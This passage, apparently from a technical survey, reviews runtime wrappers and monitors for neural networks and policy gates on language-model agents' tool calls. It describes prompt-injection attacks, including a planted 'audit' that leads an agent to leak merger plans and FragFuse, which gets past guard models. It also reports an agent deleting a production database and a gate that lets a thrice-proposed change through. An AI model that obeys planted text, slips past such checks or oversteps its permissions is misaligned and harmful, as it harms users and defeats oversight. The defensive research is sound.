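A car that reads 100 signs a day in these conditions could misread two a week without exceeding the 0.3% bound. The bound also applies only to the group's average error rate. If one sign in 500 has a sticker and the network misreads only those signs, 0.2% of its readings are wrong and the bound holds, but the wrapper reports the same 0.3% for a stickered sign as for a clean one. And if the tree has 20 groups, each with a 95% bound, one of the bounds could easily be too low.

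### What breaks the bound

The most important assumption is that the car will be used in the conditions that the test images represent. Suppose the engineers collected no images of snow and the tree has no factor for it. On a bright winter morning, the wrapper would put a sign half covered in snow in the sharp, dry, daylight group and report 0.3%. The calculation would not reveal the mistake. A scope check might, but only if it included temperature or season.

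Unlike a Simplex wrapper's proof, the bound also applies to only one version of the network, so engineers have to rerun the test images after every update.

The test cases must also be independent. If the 1,000 images were ten photographs each of 100 signs, and the network always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the engineers would have only 100 independent cases and a bound of 3%. This problem arises when a camera photographs each sign repeatedly. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, using images of German signs with nine kinds of added damage, including rain, haze and motion blur. The network misread 7.89% of single images. When the car took a majority vote over the images so far, the average error fell to 5.57%, and after ten images it was 3.69%.

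Groß and colleagues found that multiplying the error rates of successive readings, so that two readings at 8% give 0.64%, produced estimates that were almost all too low, because fog or a dirty lens that spoils one image usually spoils the next. Their own wrapper instead gives the tree extra factors about the series, such as the share of earlier readings that agree with the current vote. For 65.9% of cases, it could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% with 99.9% confidence. Nearly all the errors must then lie in the other third of cases, where about 15% of the votes would be wrong and the car can be more careful.

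However, the calibration images came from only 392 approaches to a sign, each in 28 simulated settings. A formula that treated every image as independent would give bounds that are too low, so the 99.9% should probably be treated with caution. Groß and colleagues also left out the scope check because all their images came from the intended use.

The same two weaknesses appear in a medical application. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) put wrappers around small neural networks that identify types of white blood cell from laser measurements. Their factors included how crowded the surrounding region of the plot was and how many cells in the same cluster had the same label. The wrapper turns its bounds on the error rate into a range for the cell count. For example, using invented numbers, if a network labels 600 of 1,000 cells as lymphocytes, with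 a bound of 1% on those labels and 2% on the other 400, the range runs from 594 to 608. A doctor can use this range directly and see on the plot where the doubtful cells lie. But the 2.3 million calibration cells came from 33 healthy people, and Jöckel and colleagues built no scope check. Doctors would want the counts to find immune disorders, and patients with those disorders may be the least like the calibration data.

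### How readable is the tree?

An expert can follow the tree and object to it, for example because it treats light rain and a downpour alike. This is its main advantage over a confidence score from inside a network. But its estimates jump at the boundaries between groups. If the tree splits at 15 metres, a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 may get quite different error bounds. Gerber and colleagues tested softer trees that blend neighbouring groups. These gave smoother estimates but were harder to interpret, since up to 256 groups can contribute to one estimate in a tree eight levels deep. Their most accurate alternative, a random forest, averages many trees, and a reader would have to examine all of them.

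The measurements that go into the tree may not be transparent either. Gerber and colleagues mention that the wrapper could detect rain with a rain sensor or with another neural network. If it uses a neural network, people can read how the wrapper responds to rain but not how it decides that it is raining.

### Refusing to answer

*Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability* (Mena, Pujol and Vitrià, 2020) considers a company that buys a text classifier as an online service and has no access to its internals or training data. For each product review, the classifier outputs two probabilities, such as 0.8 for positive and 0.2 for negative. The company wants to know which answers to discard.

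The wrapper is a second neural network that takes the same review and outputs a number, β. Multiplying the classifier's probabilities by β gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about probabilities that add up to 1. The distribution's average is still the classifier's 0.8 and 0.2, but β determines how widely random draws vary around it. Draws typically differ from 0.8 by about 0.04 if β is 100, and by about 0.18 if β is 4. The wrapper averages a number of draws and calculates the entropy of the result, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and highest when the two are equal. It then rejects the reviews with the highest entropy.

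The team trained classifiers on one kind of review and applied them to another.

| Classifier trained on | Applied to | Accuracy with no rejection | 10% rejected | 20% rejected | 30% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Film reviews | 77.1% | 82.4% | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| Film reviews | Yelp reviews | 82.1% | 88.0% | 92.1% | 94.2% |
| Electronics reviews | Music reviews | 90.4% | 95.0% | 96.5% | 97.3% |
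| Music reviews | Electronics reviews | 79.9% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 90.5% |

Without rejection, the classifier gets about 229 of 1,000 film reviews wrong. If the wrapper rejects 300 of the classifier's answers, about 45 of the remaining 700 are wrong. The wrapper catches roughly 80% of the errors, but it also rejects about 116 correct answers, or 15% of all the correct answers. For music reviews, the same policy also catches about 80% of the errors, but the classifier makes only 96, so some 220 of the 300 rejected answers are correct. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to rejected cases. A company that is merely collecting recommendations can discard them, while a hospital has to find somebody to deal with them.

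The method calls for caution because the average of the Dirichlet distribution doesn't depend on β, so with enough draws the wrapper's score should become the entropy of the classifier's own output. Mena and colleagues used that same entropy as their baseline and report that the wrapper beat it in all four tests. Going by the published formulas, the improvement must come from the limited number of draws or from some detail they leave out.

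Training the wrapper also requires labelled examples of the new kind of review. A company that has those could train its own classifier instead, and the classifier that the team trained directly on film reviews was 83.3% accurate without rejecting any. The wrapper is itself a neural network, so nobody can trace why it marks a particular review as uncertain.

### Rejection with a guarantee

A rejection threshold can come with a statistical guarantee. In conformal prediction and related methods, engineers set the threshold on labelled calibration cases so that errors on new cases stay below a chosen rate. *SCOPE* (2026) applies this approach to language models that judge which of two answers is better. With a target of 10%, a specialised judge's error rate stayed at or below the target on all three benchmarks. On one of them, the judge still answered 99.6% of cases, which implies that it would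 have been wrong on at most about 10.4% of cases without rejection. It therefore met or nearly met the target without the wrapper. The tests also showed that an uncertainty score that works for general-purpose models can be entirely uninformative for a specialised one.

These results are averages over 1,000 random splits of each benchmark, so the calibration and test cases were alike, as the guarantee requires. An unrelated method with the same name, *SCOPE* (2026), rejects requests that fall outside a language-model service's purpose. It controls how often the service rejects legitimate requests, as long as future traffic is statistically interchangeable with the calibration traffic. The experiments used stored requests in shuffled order, and the paper acknowledges that real traffic may change over time or adapt to the system.

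Statisticians have ways to relax the assumption. According to *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), a robust version of conformal prediction tolerates change up to a limit that engineers must set beforehand, and a higher limit requires more calibration data. An adaptive version, which adjusts as results come in, can handle any change but gives a slightly weaker guarantee. It also requires information about which earlier predictions were wrong, which may never be available in some cases, such as when a car misreads a sign.

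Sometimes the model itself changes. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines what happens when a language model runs with different settings from those used in calibration. If nobody knows which settings are active, one remedy is to list the possible configurations, calibrate for each, and always apply the most cautious threshold. This protects against the listed configurations but makes answers less decisive, even when the model is running normally.

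### Watching the network's internal activity

A wrapper can also look for signs that the network is processing an input in an unusual way. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) note that a classifier must choose one of the categories it knows. If it has learned only the digits 0 to 4, it will label a picture of a 7 as one of those five. Its confidence score does little to reveal the mistake. When the researchers trained a network on three types of clothing and showed it a fourth, it tended to assign nearly all the probability to one or two of the known types, much as it did for familiar images.

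One monitor records the output of individual neurons in the layers just before the answer. For each category, it finds the lowest and highest value of each neuron across the training images that the network classified correctly. These ranges form a box. In an example with two neurons, the training images of one category gave values from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. If the network later assigns a new image to this category while the neurons output 0.02 and 0.30, the monitor accepts the answer. If they output 0.20 and 0.30, it raises an alarm because 0.20 is outside the first neuron's range. In practice, the monitor first divides each category into clusters and draws a box around each, because one large box would include large areas where no training images fall.

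The monitor can never reject an image that helped to build its boxes. If the boxes covered every value that the known categories can produce, every alarm would be genuine. Nobody can confirm this for real photographs, so some false alarms are likely. The monitor also misses any unfamiliar image whose values fall inside the box for its predicted category.

Designers can trade false alarms against missed unknowns by changing the size of the boxes. In a test with five known and five unknown handwritten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false alarms but let more unknown digits through. Traffic signs were harder because each type had fewer than 1,000 training images, too few to fill out the boxes. The team therefore used coarser clusters and made the boxes 10% larger. The check took less than a millisecond per image on a laptop.

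It is debatable whether this monitor counts as transparent. Its mechanism is transparent, since a technician can trace any alarm to a particular neuron and its permitted range, and can predict the monitor's verdict from the neurons' outputs. But nobody knows what a value of 0.20 in that neuron means, so nobody can argue that the limit ought to be 0.25. A layer of 84 neurons and 43 types of sign also requires 7,224 limits, even with only one box per type. Like the 50,000 maximum doses in the insulin example, these limits are easy to look up but impossible to justify. The monitor also gives up some of a wrapper's independence, because it needs access to the network's internals and engineers must rebuild it whenever they retrain the network.

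### Checking whether an output makes sense

Some wrong answers are implausible enough for a readable rule to catch. He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), monitor a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading from camera images while it taxis along a runway. One rule limits the size of the network's position estimate. Another raises an alarm if a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts for over ten seconds, so brief errors that the steering will correct anyway don't trigger it. If the estimates violate a rule, the system can switch to a simpler method of navigation or stop the aircraft.

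The rules are readable, but the numbers in them come from statistical analysis of simulated runs. When the limit on how far the aircraft could stray from the centre line was 30 feet, almost no runs passed. At 40 feet about half did, and a large enough limit would pass every run, including those in which the aircraft left the runway. The rules also miss errors that look normal. If an insect on the lens made the network report a steady, central position while the aircraft drifted, the output would satisfy every rule about the size or duration of an error. Catching such an error requires independent information, such as data from a second sensor, which the design by He and colleagues can use.

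Leilani Gilpin's reasonableness monitors test a model's outputs against explicit common-sense knowledge. Suppose the network reads a 120 km/h limit in a narrow street beside a school. A monitor with the statements "schools are in built-up areas" and "built-up areas have low speed limits" could reject the reading and print those statements as its reason. Henzinger and colleagues describe her design as a hierarchy in which each component has a monitor and a committee of monitors oversees each group of components. In a car, a committee could detect that the camera reports a pedestrian where the distance sensor reports empty road, even though neither report is strange by itself.

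Such a monitor is more transparent than the boxes because, like any readable rule, it gives the true reason for a rejection. But if the network reads a 30 sign as 50, the monitor will probably accept the reading, since a limit of 50 is reasonable in most towns. Common sense also has exceptions. A monitor that contains the statement "road signs don't move" would flag a road sign carried along a motorway by a lorry as absurd.

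### Does detecting unfamiliar inputs catch errors?

Many of these monitors respond to unfamiliar inputs, but the car's passengers care about wrong answers. A network may read a sign correctly in an odd orange sunset yet misread a clean one at noon. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) therefore proposes calling an input "in distribution" only if the model performs well on it. This is the right goal, but it doesn't provide a test, because nobody on the road has the correct answer to compare with.

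Even recognising unfamiliar inputs can be difficult. *Epistemic Wrapping for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) tested models trained on handwritten digits by showing them pictures of clothing, which any person could easily tell from digits. Given a random picture of clothing and a random digit, the wrapper assigned higher uncertainty to the clothing only 67% of the time, compared with 53% for its baseline and 50% for guessing.

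Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) reports a clearer separation with SafeML, a method that compares the statistics of recent images with those of the training images. Artificially damaged pictures of road signs and of people were much further from the training data than undamaged ones. This shows that SafeML can detect a change in conditions, but not how many of the network's errors an alarm would have prevented. Because SafeML compares collections of images, it can't identify an individual bad reading.

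*Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) uses five networks to predict how fast the plasma in a fusion reactor will drift out of control, and treats disagreement among them as a warning. The average error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the least disagreement and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the most. Disagreement also rose with distance from the training data, so in this study less familiar cases tended to have larger errors. Part of the difference in error between the two quarters may arise because fast-growing instabilities produce both larger disagreements and larger errors. An operator also can't tell from these averages how many of the worst predictions a given alarm threshold would catch.

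*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) reports the most encouraging result. As photographs were damaged more severely, the uncertainty scores remained almost equally good at giving wrong answers higher scores than right ones, even when the classifier's accuracy fell below 25%. But a wrapper using those scores can still accept many wrong answers. If only 25 of 100 answers are right and the wrapper accepts 50, at least half of the accepted answers are wrong, even if the ranking is perfect. A threshold that engineers chose in clear weather could accept far too many answers in such bad conditions, when the car shouldn't be using the network to read signs at all.

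## How do explicit rules constrain language-model agents?

A software agent's commands are often easier to check than a network's reading of a road sign, which nobody can write a rule to verify. This is because each command has a name and arguments, and a database may hold the facts needed to decide whether the command is allowed.

In a language-model agent, software runs some of the model's text as commands, known as tool calls. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, might output the name of a tool for changing flights, with a booking code and a new flight number. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then chooses another tool call or reports that it has finished. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places its security checks at the tool call because an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls.

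### A rule in the prompt is a request

Developers often write their rules into the prompt, the instructions the model receives before it starts work. The model processes a rule such as "never change a basic economy booking" as text, alongside the customer's messages and the results of earlier tool calls. The rule makes a forbidden call less likely, but no software stops the call if the model makes it anyway. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. One of her examples is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions not to change anything.

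An attacker can also give the model instructions by hiding them in an email or document that the agent will read, which is called indirect prompt injection. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini to summarise an outside document and email the summary. The document contained a demand, disguised as a compulsory audit, to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address. Although its prompt prohibited leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. With a gate checking its calls, it sent them in none of 15 trials, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

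GPT-4.1 mini is a small and fairly old model. Newer models resist such tricks much better, though some still work. A prompt rule is still worth writing because it steers the agent towards calls that the gate will accept.

### A booking that must stay as it is

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) defines a gate as a function that takes a tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The gate changes nothing in the database and doesn't consult a language model, so the same call in the same state always gets the same answer.

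Suppose an airline forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets (the details of this example are invented, though Reddy and colleagues did test a gate for such tickets). The tool for changing flights checks only that the booking exists and the new flight has a free seat. The gate adds one rule:

reject if tool = "change flights" and cabin(booking) = "basic economy"

1. A customer asks to move booking K7Q2 from Tuesday to Thursday and says that it is a standard economy ticket.
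2. The model believes the customer and outputs a call to change flights, with K7Q2 and the Thursday flight as arguments.
3. The gate holds the call and looks up K7Q2 in the airline's database, which lists the cabin as basic economy.
4. Both conditions of the rule are true, so the gate rejects the call. The tool never runs, and the customer keeps the Tuesday flight. Instead of the tool's usual result, the model receives a message that K7Q2 is a basic economy booking and the airline doesn't allow changes to it.
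5. The model explains this to the customer and offers to look for a new ticket. If it repeats the call instead, the gate rejects it again.

Without the gate, the tool would have made the change and returned a normal confirmation. The agent would have told the customer that everything was in order, and the airline would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

The gate guarantees that this tool never changes the flights on a booking that the database lists as basic economy, provided that every call to the tool passes through the gate and the gate works. Reddy and colleagues' gates let a call through if their own code crashes. This avoids some false alarms, but it means that the guarantee doesn't hold when a bug crashes the gate.

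The gate also relies on the database being correct, and other tools can change the database. If the agent can upgrade tickets, it could move K7Q2 to standard economy and then change the flight, and the gate would allow the flight change. This may be a loophole, or it may be an upgrade the airline wants to sell. The rule doesn't specify which, so somebody has to decide and perhaps write a second rule. A gate can also hold a call until a person approves it, which would let a supervisor make an exception for a customer travelling to a funeral.

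### Why blocking calls raised task success

Reddy and colleagues found a case where gates improved an agent's performance, although wrappers usually reduce it somewhat. They tested GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays the customer and another serves as the agent. The benchmark scores the database at the end of the conversation. In five trials of each of 50 tasks, the agent succeeded in 74 of 250 trials (29.6%) without gates and 105 (42.0%) with four gates. In a repeat of the test with 15 new trials per task, success rose from 30.8% to 43.1%.

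In 78% of the observed failures, the database was wrong at the end but no tool had returned an error. Once an agent has cancelled a booking it should have left alone, it has usually failed the task, and it gets no signal prompting it to repair the damage. A gate helps because it stops the cancellation while the task can still succeed, and the rejection message gives the agent a reason to try something else.

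The pattern of gains fits this account. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. Consistency also matters to an airline, because the agent handles each customer's request only once. The share of tasks that the agent solved in all five trials rose from 8% to 26%.

In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 solved it in all 16 trials with gates and in at most one of 16 without them. A better prompt probably wouldn't help, because the model has the rule but the wrong facts, while the gate takes the facts from the database. Agents don't always recover after a gate rejects an action, though. In another task, the agent kept running into the same gate and failed all five trials.

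Reddy and colleagues also audited each gate, including a basic economy gate that was not among the four in the main test. They counted a rejection as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the call. The last column gives the change in task success, in percentage points, when they removed that gate and kept the other four.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | False alarms | Effect of removing it |
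|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must meet the fare rules | 161 | 161 | 0 | −2 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 | +3 |
| Baggage must match the allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 | +3 |
| No changes to basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | +6 |
| Number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 | 0 | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although it is as readable as the others. The passenger gate never made a mistake, but the agent did better without it, so even correct rejections don't always help. Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement. Its perfect record is better evidence for this than the last column, because removing the gate lowered the score by only 2 points, while scores on tasks without any rejections changed by 5 points in the same experiment.

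Gates add little where the tools already enforce the rules. In the benchmark's retail tasks, for example, a tool returns an error if the agent tries to cancel an order that has already shipped. With gates, the agent succeeded in 37 of 64 trials, down from 40, largely because a bug made a gate reject corrected calls that the tool would have accepted. An airline that controls its own tools may do better to build the rule into the tool.

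The study has two weaknesses that leave the cause of the improvement uncertain. The team wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the only set of tasks they had, so the gates may fit those tasks unusually well. The agent may also have improved because a rejection gave it a second chance. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested the second possibility with JevAct, a gate that combines code with a model that answers yes-or-no questions. In one trial of each airline task, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50% of the time with no gate, 68% with the code checks alone, and 50% with a gate that rejected every change once, whatever it was. So for GPT-4.1 it mattered which calls the gate rejected. In a separate test with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, random rejections helped as much as real ones.

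Some of the more capable models benefit as well. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in a test that Reddy and colleagues ran only once. On the same airline tasks, Palumbo and colleagues' own gate, FORGE, raised GPT-5.2 from 63.0% to 77.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.5% to 86.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. The gate typically took less than a millisecond per decision, and the average conversation lengthened from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds.

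### Rules about more than one call

Checking the basic economy rule requires one call and one database record. Other rules depend on who is involved, what the user asked for, or what the agent has read since it started, and several designs extend the gate to cover them.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. One of their rules reads, in effect:

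trigger: transfer of money
check: recipient is not a family member
enforce: ask the user

AgentSpec checks a language-model agent's actions against explicit rules. For example, if a user tells the agent to send $100 to Bob, a rule can let the payment through when Bob is the user's son, but make the agent pause and ask when it has picked a new colleague called Bob. A rule can also stop the action, run a preset one, or ask a language model to reconsider the plan, though this last option is less predictable than the other three. Anyone can read such a rule, but they have to trust the code that decides who counts as family. In tests, hand-written rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe actions by code-running agents and all the hazardous actions in ten categories of robot task, and the checks took milliseconds. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the robot tasks caught about 71% of the hazards.

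Progent takes the opposite approach and blocks every call that its policy doesn't list. Suppose a user asks the agent to do whatever is on the to-do list in a certain email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes adding permission to read emails and post to Slack. A solver, a program that decides questions of logic, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If it would, the change needs approval, but a change that only removes permissions takes effect immediately.

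Suppose one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The instruction may fool the model that proposes policy changes, but that model can only propose adding permission to send email, and the solver will classify the change as an expansion. Progent therefore guarantees that the agent gains no permission without approval. People still have to trust the first policy, which a language model writes from the user's request, and whoever approves the expansions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, only 6% of policy changes needed approval. That is a light burden, but someone who has just approved several sensible requests may not check the next one carefully.

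Progent's rules check a call's arguments but not where their contents came from. In the example, the policy fixes the recipient of the Slack message but not its text, so a planted instruction could still distort the summary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent does not cover attacks on the agent's written answers.

FORGE can express rules about origin. An email to an outside address may be harmless if the agent has read only a public document, and a leak if it has also read a confidential file, even when the two calls look alike. FORGE therefore records every message, call and result in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. One of its rules, put into words, is:

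deny if the action sends data outside, depends on untrusted input, and depends on confidential data

Dependence passes along the graph's arrows. If a supplier's document influences one agent's message, and that message influences a second agent's email, the email depends on the document. The same graph can enforce the order of work. In one case study, a coding agent could not publish its code until security scans had covered every recent edit.

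Nobody can see which parts of a conversation a model used, so FORGE treats each message as depending on everything the model had received. This catches every influence within the conversation, but it will also block some emails that the untrusted document did not influence. The guarantee requires correct file labels, a complete record of events, and monitoring of every channel through which the agent can send data. A program that opens its own network connection would bypass FORGE.

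CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restructures the agent so that the planning model never receives untrusted text. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted material and returns values, such as an address or a date, but can't send instructions to the planning model. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and permitted readers. A planted instruction therefore can't add a step to the plan. It might still corrupt an address that the second model extracts, so a policy checks the tags before each tool call.

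The separation also blocks legitimate instructions. In the to-do example, CaMeL's planner would not receive the list's instruction to provide a summary on Slack unless the user included it in the request. The design also depends on the interpreter, the tags and the policies being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that features of that language make it hard to prove in advance how data will flow through them.

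Some facts that a rule needs are not in any record, such as whether an account number came from the user or from a suspicious email. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a language model answer narrow questions about such facts by choosing from a fixed list. Fixed rules then combine these answers with facts from the records to make the decision. Before the rules are used, a solver searches for a combination of facts under which they would break a stated safety requirement. If it finds none, this proves that the rules meet the requirement given the facts they receive, but not that those facts are true. If planted text causes the model to record a criminal's account number as the user's own, the rules will still send the money to the criminal, even when applied correctly.

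### What protection against planted instructions costs

Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before. Other teams found greater losses in usefulness. Palumbo and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 949 attacked ones. In all the tests below, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence.

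| Gate | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| List of tools that a model picks for each request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, rules on each action and the origin of its arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow rules | 33.2% | 0.6% |

The strict rules forbid any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the conversation, which rules out a good deal of ordinary office work. The average run took 5.9 seconds with no gate, 7.7 with the rules on origin and 10.2 with the strict rules. Going from the list of tools to the rules on origin stops about two more attacks in every hundred and loses eleven more ordinary tasks. A bank might accept that, but somebody planning a holiday probably wouldn't. (Some of the remaining attacks count as successes only because the agent attempted a call that FORGE then blocked. Without those,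 the rate for the rules on origin is 0.2%.)

FORGE raised average task success on the airline benchmark but lowered it on AgentDojo. Airline tasks usually fail because the agent makes a forbidden call, so blocking that call helps. AgentDojo's ordinary tasks contain no attack, and many require the agent to act on text from outside, so a rule against trusting such text interferes with them.

Zhang and colleagues compared ActGov with other designs on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent often has to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. These results are for DeepSeek-v4-pro:

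| Gate | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8% | 6.1% | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| ActGov | 75.5% | 0% | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Progent | 81.6% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.4% |
| CaMeL | 20.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

ActGov's developers ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL to fit the benchmarks. CaMeL completed no AgentDyn task with any of the four models they tried, which suggests that the adapted version could hardly operate there. Such a result would also be expected from a design that fixes its plan before reading anything. ActGov had an advantage because its rules were refined on half of each benchmark's attack cases, with people reviewing them. When the developers applied the AgentDojo rules to AgentDyn, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 10% of its tasks. A company that adds new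 tools will therefore probably need to revise its rules.

Results from different papers can't be ranked against each other because the teams used different models and attacks. Even without any defence, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time in tests by Shi and colleagues, 25.2% in tests by Palumbo and colleagues, and 6.1% in tests by Zhang and colleagues with DeepSeek.

### Rules that no predicate captures

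A gate can check a ticket's cabin class, but nobody can write a test on a few fields for whether the agent was rude, flattered a distressed user or gave up on a problem too soon. Developers can give rules about such behavior to a guardrail model, a second model that reads the conversation or the proposed action and judges whether it is acceptable. In Baracaldo's example of content moderation, a program can enforce a list of forbidden words exactly, but only a model can look for hateful speech in general. She recommends exact enforcement wherever the rule is precise enough, and a model for the rest.

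The JevAct experiments give some idea of how much code and a guardrail model each contribute. On the airline tasks, the guardrail model's questions alone raised GPT-4.1's success from 50% to 57%, compared with 68% for code alone and 72% for both together. With one trial of 50 tasks, the difference between 68% and 72% is two tasks. Code accounted for most of the improvement because the deciding facts were mostly in the records. In the benchmark's telecom tasks, agents often gave up before trying every remedy, and no database field shows whether a remedy has been tried, so the guardrail model judged which steps were still open. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three trials rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, but this gain did not appear in a further test where a different model played the customer.

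A guardrail model adds a second opaque component. People can test it but can't prove it correct, and an attacker can try to fool both it and the agent. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless text in the agent's long-term memory. It got past GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent, three guards that rely on models. She also advises against using a model to guard itself. A trick that works on the agent may well work on an identical copy.

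JevAct has another gap, this one deliberate. After the gate has sent a proposed change back twice, it lets the next proposal through unchecked so that the agent can't get stuck. This makes sense for a tool meant to improve reliability, but it means an agent can get a change past even the code checks by proposing it three times.

An airline that wants both kinds of protection can let the guardrail model reject calls or refer them to a supervisor, but never overrule a rejection by the code. If an attacker then fools the model, the code still enforces the rule on basic economy. Neither component can catch every mistake. In a sample of 101 incorrect calls from JevAct's development, 42 violated none of the rules its questions covered, because the questions came from the company's policy and not from the customer's request. For example, an agent may move a flexible ticket to Friday when the customer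 wanted Thursday without breaking any of the airline's rules.

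## Are the rules correct, and can people still read them?

A gate enforces a wrong rule as reliably as a right one, as the baggage gate in the airline tests showed. Engineers who put a wrapper around a model don't have to understand the model, but they have to write down what it must not do, which may not be easier.

### Wrong rules, missing rules and rules that block everything

A phone company's policy tells its staff to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn such sentences into rules for a gate. The model turned this one into a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time staff should send them. In recordings of an agent working without a gate, the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful conversations.

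A rule can also be missing. In one of the same team's travel tests, planted text led an agent to email the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address the user had mentioned in the request. The written policy forbade sending such details to an address only if the user had not named it, so the email broke no rule and the gate let it through.

Other rules make work impossible. A shop's policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation. The language model's first version of this rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that look customers up, so no agent could have authenticated anyone. Two sensible rules can also conflict. Baracaldo gives the example of an agent that is forbidden to send emails but must alert an emergency contact if a user threatens self-harm. Somebody has to decide in advance which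 rule takes priority, as hospitals do when they let an emergency doctor open the chart of another doctor's patient.

### Where rules come from

Engineers can write rules by hand, from their knowledge of the tools and of past accidents. Hazard analysis makes this more systematic by starting from a harm and working back to its causes. For the insulin pump, the harm might be dangerously low blood glucose, and the causes might include one oversized dose, several ordinary doses close together, and an ordinary dose after a missed meal. The four-hour cap deals with the first two. The third needs a rule about meals, which the pump can't apply unless somebody enters when the patient has eaten.

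The analysis covers only the causes that people think of. In a 1993 passage that MIRI quotes, John Fox argued that formal methods, testing and hazard analysis all depend on designers predicting the circumstances in which people will use the system. He considered this unrealistic for any system in an open environment.

Many organisations have written policies for their staff, and a language model can translate these into rules. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) gives an example from a car, where the policy is to close all windows if they are open more than 20% when the air conditioning goes on. The executable rule fetches each window's position and adds a command to close every window above 20%, so a window that is open 10% stays open. The policy could also mean that every window should close if any one of them is above 20%, and a tester who tries the rule with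 all the windows wide open won't notice the difference.

### How NOMOS compiles a policy

NOMOS is a compiler, a program that turns a written policy into rules for a gate. It works in four passes, and only the second uses a language model:

1. Software splits the policy into clauses and records which section each came from.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list, such as "cabin is basic economy", and names the tools that the rule should guard. It can't invent conditions or write code. Because its answers vary, it does this five times.
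3. Software checks every candidate rule and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It then merges duplicates and drops any rule that too few of the five runs produced.
4. Software writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of every repair and rejection.

People have to prepare the list of conditions and the code that tests each one. The list for the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench has 34 conditions.

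A finished rule is either a prohibition, which blocks a tool while its condition holds, or a precondition, which blocks a tool until its condition holds. When a fact is missing, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it, so the compiler uses preconditions for clauses about approval.

The checks in the third pass need only the candidate rule, the published list of tools and their arguments, and two small tables about the conditions. This is what happened to the candidates for two of the policies:

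| Candidate rules | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired: blocked a tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired: required approval just to read a record | 5 | 0 |
| Needed an argument that the guarded tool doesn't take | 8 rejected | 1 repaired |
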